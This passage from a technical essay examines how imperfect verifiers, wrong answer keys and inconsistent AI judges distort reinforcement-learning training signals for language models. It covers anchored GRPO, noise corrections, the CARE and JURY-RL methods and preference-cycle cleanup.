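A final-answer check only compares the result with an answer key, so rollout B passes. It may also ignore part of the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a checker that tests whether two answers are numerically equal. Given the prompt "Write 16/64 in lowest terms", such a checker could accept 16/64 itself. A checker that compares the text exactly has the opposite fault and would reject 12/36 when the key has 1/3.

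In GSM8K and MATH, the answer key is the last line or boxed result of the reference solution. Checking the solution against that key compares it with itself, so even a wrong solution will almost always pass. The solution's correctness depends on how careful its writer was.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Passing them doesn't show that the program works on other inputs. For example, a sorting program that crashes on an empty list can pass if no test includes one.

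A formal proof is much stricter. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But someone must first translate the question into Lean, and the proof covers only the translation. Suppose the question asks for the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6. If the translation omits "smallest", Lean will accept a proof for 24 as well as one for 12. Also, a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 doesn't show that other ways of reaching 1/4 are valid.

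### A wrong answer key

The following case is new reasoning from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose the textbook solution contains an error and ends in 1/8, so the answer key is also 1/8. The policy generates eight rollouts that all give the correct answer, 1/4, and the verifier marks all eight wrong.

An anchor can make an otherwise harmless error in the answer key harmful. Suppose the textbook solution and the key share the same mistake, so correct rollouts are marked wrong. Without an anchor, a group whose rollouts are all marked wrong gives no gradient, and the error only wastes eight rollouts. With an anchor, the textbook solution matches the key and ranks above every rollout. When the scores are equal, Liu and colleagues' anchor loss pushes the wrong solution up by 0.89 and each correct answer down by 0.11.

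A wrong answer key can also affect unanchored training, but only when the policy happens to make the same mistake. For example, if the key wrongly gives 1/8 and one rollout in eight reaches that answer, GRPO favours it over the seven correct ones. An anchor built from the wrong key introduces the mistake whether or not the policy makes it.

Wrong keys are also concentrated in the all-wrong groups, where anchors have the most effect. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard prompts, about 13 per cent of groups were all wrong. If 2 per cent of the keys were wrong and the policy never gave the keyed answer on those prompts, wrong keys would account for about 13 per cent of the all-wrong groups, more than six times their share of the data. Filtering out all-wrong groups, as DAPO does, therefore also removes most of the wrong keys.

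The problem grows as the policy improves. Once the policy has mastered a correctly keyed prompt, every rollout passes and the anchor has nothing below it. A wrongly keyed prompt keeps giving a signal until the policy learns the wrong answer. The table again assumes that 2 per cent of keys are wrong, with eight rollouts per prompt and equally difficult problems:

| Chance of solving a correctly keyed problem | Correctly keyed groups that give a signal | Share of all anchored signals that come from wrong keys |
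|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 21% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 72% |

Real problems vary in difficulty, so the share would rise less steeply than this. Still, it makes sense to drop the anchor, or ask a person to check the problem, when nearly all the rollouts agree on an answer that isn't in the key. Dropping the anchor is safer than switching to the rollouts' answer because sometimes the rollouts will share a mistake and the key will be right.

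A solution can also reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning. If the reference solution struck out the digit 6, as rollout B does, the reference would rank above rollout C, which uses a valid method but makes one division error. Training would then favour the invalid method, even if the answer key is correct.

### How common are errors in keys and tests?

The best recent figures for code come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to existing software. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates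 that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

Only flagged tasks got the closer review, so these counts leave out any faults the filter missed. But models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, so if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, those models must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports separately auditing the whole set and finding 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmer had used. The comment is brief and so carries less weight than OpenAI's audit, but it describes the same kind of fault.

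The faults that OpenAI lists would affect an anchor in different ways:

- **Overly strict tests** demand details that the prompt never mentions. The reference program passes because the tests were written around it, while equally good rollouts fail. An anchor then pushes good programs down, as in the wrong-key case, although the program it pushes up does at least work.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce, with much the same result.
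- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete programs pass. These tie with the reference program, so the anchor can't push them down. The engineers found this fault in 9.4 per cent of tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards behaviour that the tests reject. A policy that follows the instructions ends up below the anchor.

For mathematics, Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a training dataset in which more than 38 per cent of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This figure measures the checker's errors and doesn't show how many keys were wrong, but both kinds of error have a similar effect on an anchor. A correct rollout in an unusual format ranks below a reference solution in the expected one, and the policy learns the format.

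Benchmark audits give only a rough idea of how common errors are in training data. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of software projects, where tests check one particular change. APPS, GSM8K and MATH have different origins, and their training problems could have far fewer faults, or different ones.

### Training with a noisy verifier

Cai and colleagues treat an unreliable verifier as a source of random errors. Let ρ₀ be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then receives an average reward of 1 − ρ₁, and a wrong one receives ρ₀. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, these averages are 0.8 and 0.1, so right answers still receive more reward. If the errors don't depend on what the answer contains, they weaken the training signal without reversing it.

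They propose two corrections for GRPO-type training. The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

In the example, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 here. These weights average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the update pushes only against wrong answers.

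In the harshest test, the simulated verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. It rejected 5 per cent of right answers in a standard format and 45 per cent of those in a risky format, such as a decimal. Uncorrected training on this signal lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9.

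Part of that gain may come from removing GRPO's normalisation rather than from correcting the errors. Cai and colleagues feed the corrected values directly into the update because normalisation would cancel both corrections. This also lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer got the same verdict, which normalised GRPO ignores. A run with neither normalisation nor correction would separate the two effects.

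They also tested real verifiers. Training with a language model as the judge gave a lower average score than training with the rule-based checker on all four models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the judge lowered the average from 12.6 before training to 8.7, while the checker raised it to 15.9. Letting a language model overturn the checker's rejections did worse than the checker alone on three of the four models, perhaps because it also let some wrong answers through. The best results came from using the language model's rechecks of rejected answers to estimate ρ₁ and then applying the forward correction.

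None of these runs had an anchor, and two features of anchoring make their results hard to apply to anchored training. First, a wrong answer key rejects every right answer to a prompt at once, so the errors aren't independent, and a correction based on the average error rate can't undo them. Second, the anchor always passes, so only rollouts can be rejected by mistake. Equally good rollouts are equally likely to be rejected this way, so the effects on them relative to each other cancel over many groups. But every mistaken rejection also favors the anchor, which moves the policy towards the reference text and away from its own correct answers.

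### Choosing which prompts to label

Many tasks could have an answer key but don't, because experts are expensive. One substitute is a majority vote, which uses the most common final answer among the rollouts as the label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models this way. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, as the vote became less accurate and training reinforced its errors. Training stayed stable when they removed the prompts with wrong majority labels. A wrong majority label is worse than a misprint in an answer key, because it is by definition the answer the policy already gives most often.

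Their method, CARE, spends a limited budget on true labels for the prompts where the vote would do most damage. To measure that damage, they compute each rollout's GRPO advantage under the majority label and again under the true label, and take the distance between the two lists of advantages. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 1/5, and the other three differ from them:

| Right answers among the other three | Distance between the advantages |
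|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

These distances are new calculations from their formula. The last is the largest possible for eight rollouts, because every advantage reverses its sign.

Computing the distance requires the label, so CARE predicts the distance before buying one. A small classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right, using the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority labels for the prompts with the highest estimates, but with a reduced weight. For the rest, another classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are right, which determines the distance. CARE buys labels for the prompts with the largest predicted distances and drops the others from training. The new labels also help train the classifiers.

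With a budget of 20 per cent, the averages on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest actual distance, votes for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
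| True labels for every prompt | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Labelling randomly chosen prompts did no better than labelling none, because wrong votes on the remaining prompts still pushed the policy towards wrong answers. CARE beat the version given the actual distances, so much of its advantage must come from dropping doubtful prompts. CARE recovered between 55 and 88 per cent of the gap between voting and full labelling. The labels came from a dataset that already had an answer key for every problem, and the experiment treated those keys as correct.

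CARE collects final answers rather than worked solutions, and its way of prioritizing prompts would work badly for anchoring. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, both lists of advantages are zero and so is the distance between them, because a label alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Yet a worked solution would be most useful on that prompt. A developer with a budget for anchors would need a different rule that selects prompts the policy can't solve at all.

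### Letting a proof decide on the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's majority answer instead of paying for labels. For each problem, the policy generates eight rollouts, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. The system then makes a single attempt to prove the candidate correct in Lean. If the proof succeeds, the rollouts that gave this answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

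If the majority answer can't be proved, it may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the problem with voting, while rewarding no answer would give no signal. Chen and colleagues use a fallback that ranks the minority answers by how many of the other minority rollouts agree with them, and slightly penalises the majority. Suppose five rollouts answer 1/5, two answer 1/4 and one answers 0. Their formula gives rewards of about −0.002 for 1/5, +0.108 for 1/4 and −0.204 for 0. This helps here because the runner-up, 1/4, is right, but the fallback would give it the same reward if it were wrong.

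The averages below cover nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general abilities:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, or no reward if it fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, or majority vote if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Known answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

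JURY-RL did about as well as training on known answers. Falling back on the majority answer for prompts without a proof was worse than using the majority answer for every prompt, probably because the majority is most often wrong when there is no proof.

On the training problems, the Lean system accepted 88.0 per cent of the right answers, and 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. A language model acting as judge accepted 96.1 per cent of the right answers, but only 75.9 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong answers that the Lean system "proved" to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem, and not to Lean's own checking.

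Like CARE, JURY-RL supplies verified labels and doesn't rank full solutions in a preference graph. A developer could keep a rollout with a proved answer and use it as an anchor in a later group, with the advantage that the anchor was generated by the policy itself. But the rollout's working would still be unchecked, and this approach can't produce an anchor for a problem on which every rollout is wrong.

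### Tasks without a verifiably best answer

No answer key, test or theorem can verify a eulogy, a business plan or advice to a friend. Developers often use a language model to compare such answers in pairs, but the comparisons may not produce a ranking. The model may rate A above B, B above C, and C above A. In that case none of the three is the best, and a preference graph can't represent the result because its arrows must not form a loop.

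Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, gave AI judges four answers to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and found such cycles in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. The rate was 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 62.5 per cent of cases, so these judges are far from random.

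The researchers interpret the cycles as random errors by the judge, not as evidence that no best answer exists. That is plausible for much of what they measured. Even so, when the judge's preferences for a prompt form a cycle, they can't be used to certify an anchor unless one answer beats all those in the cycle.

Consistency doesn't verify an answer either, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects both its consistency and its accuracy. With one set of instructions, Qwen3-32B had a cycle rate of 6.7 per cent and an accuracy of 85.7 per cent. With more cautious instructions, it declared more ties and so had fewer chances to contradict itself. Its cycle rate fell to 2.3 per cent, but its accuracy also fell, to 76.8 per cent.

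To remove the cycles, Liu, Zhang and colleagues order the answers mainly by wins minus losses and delete the arrows that conflict with that order. Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when trained on the cleaned comparisons, and 51.6 when trained with plain win rates. The standard deviations were about 1, so the gain is uncertain. The cleaned graph always has at least one answer at the top, but in a cycle of three, each answer has one win and one loss, so the choice of winner is arbitrary.

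A developer could still rank an expert's answer above all the rollouts, but that answer would show what one person likes, and training would favour it over rollouts that other readers might reasonably prefer. The weighted arrows mentioned earlier could at least make such a comparison count for less, though they are still untested.
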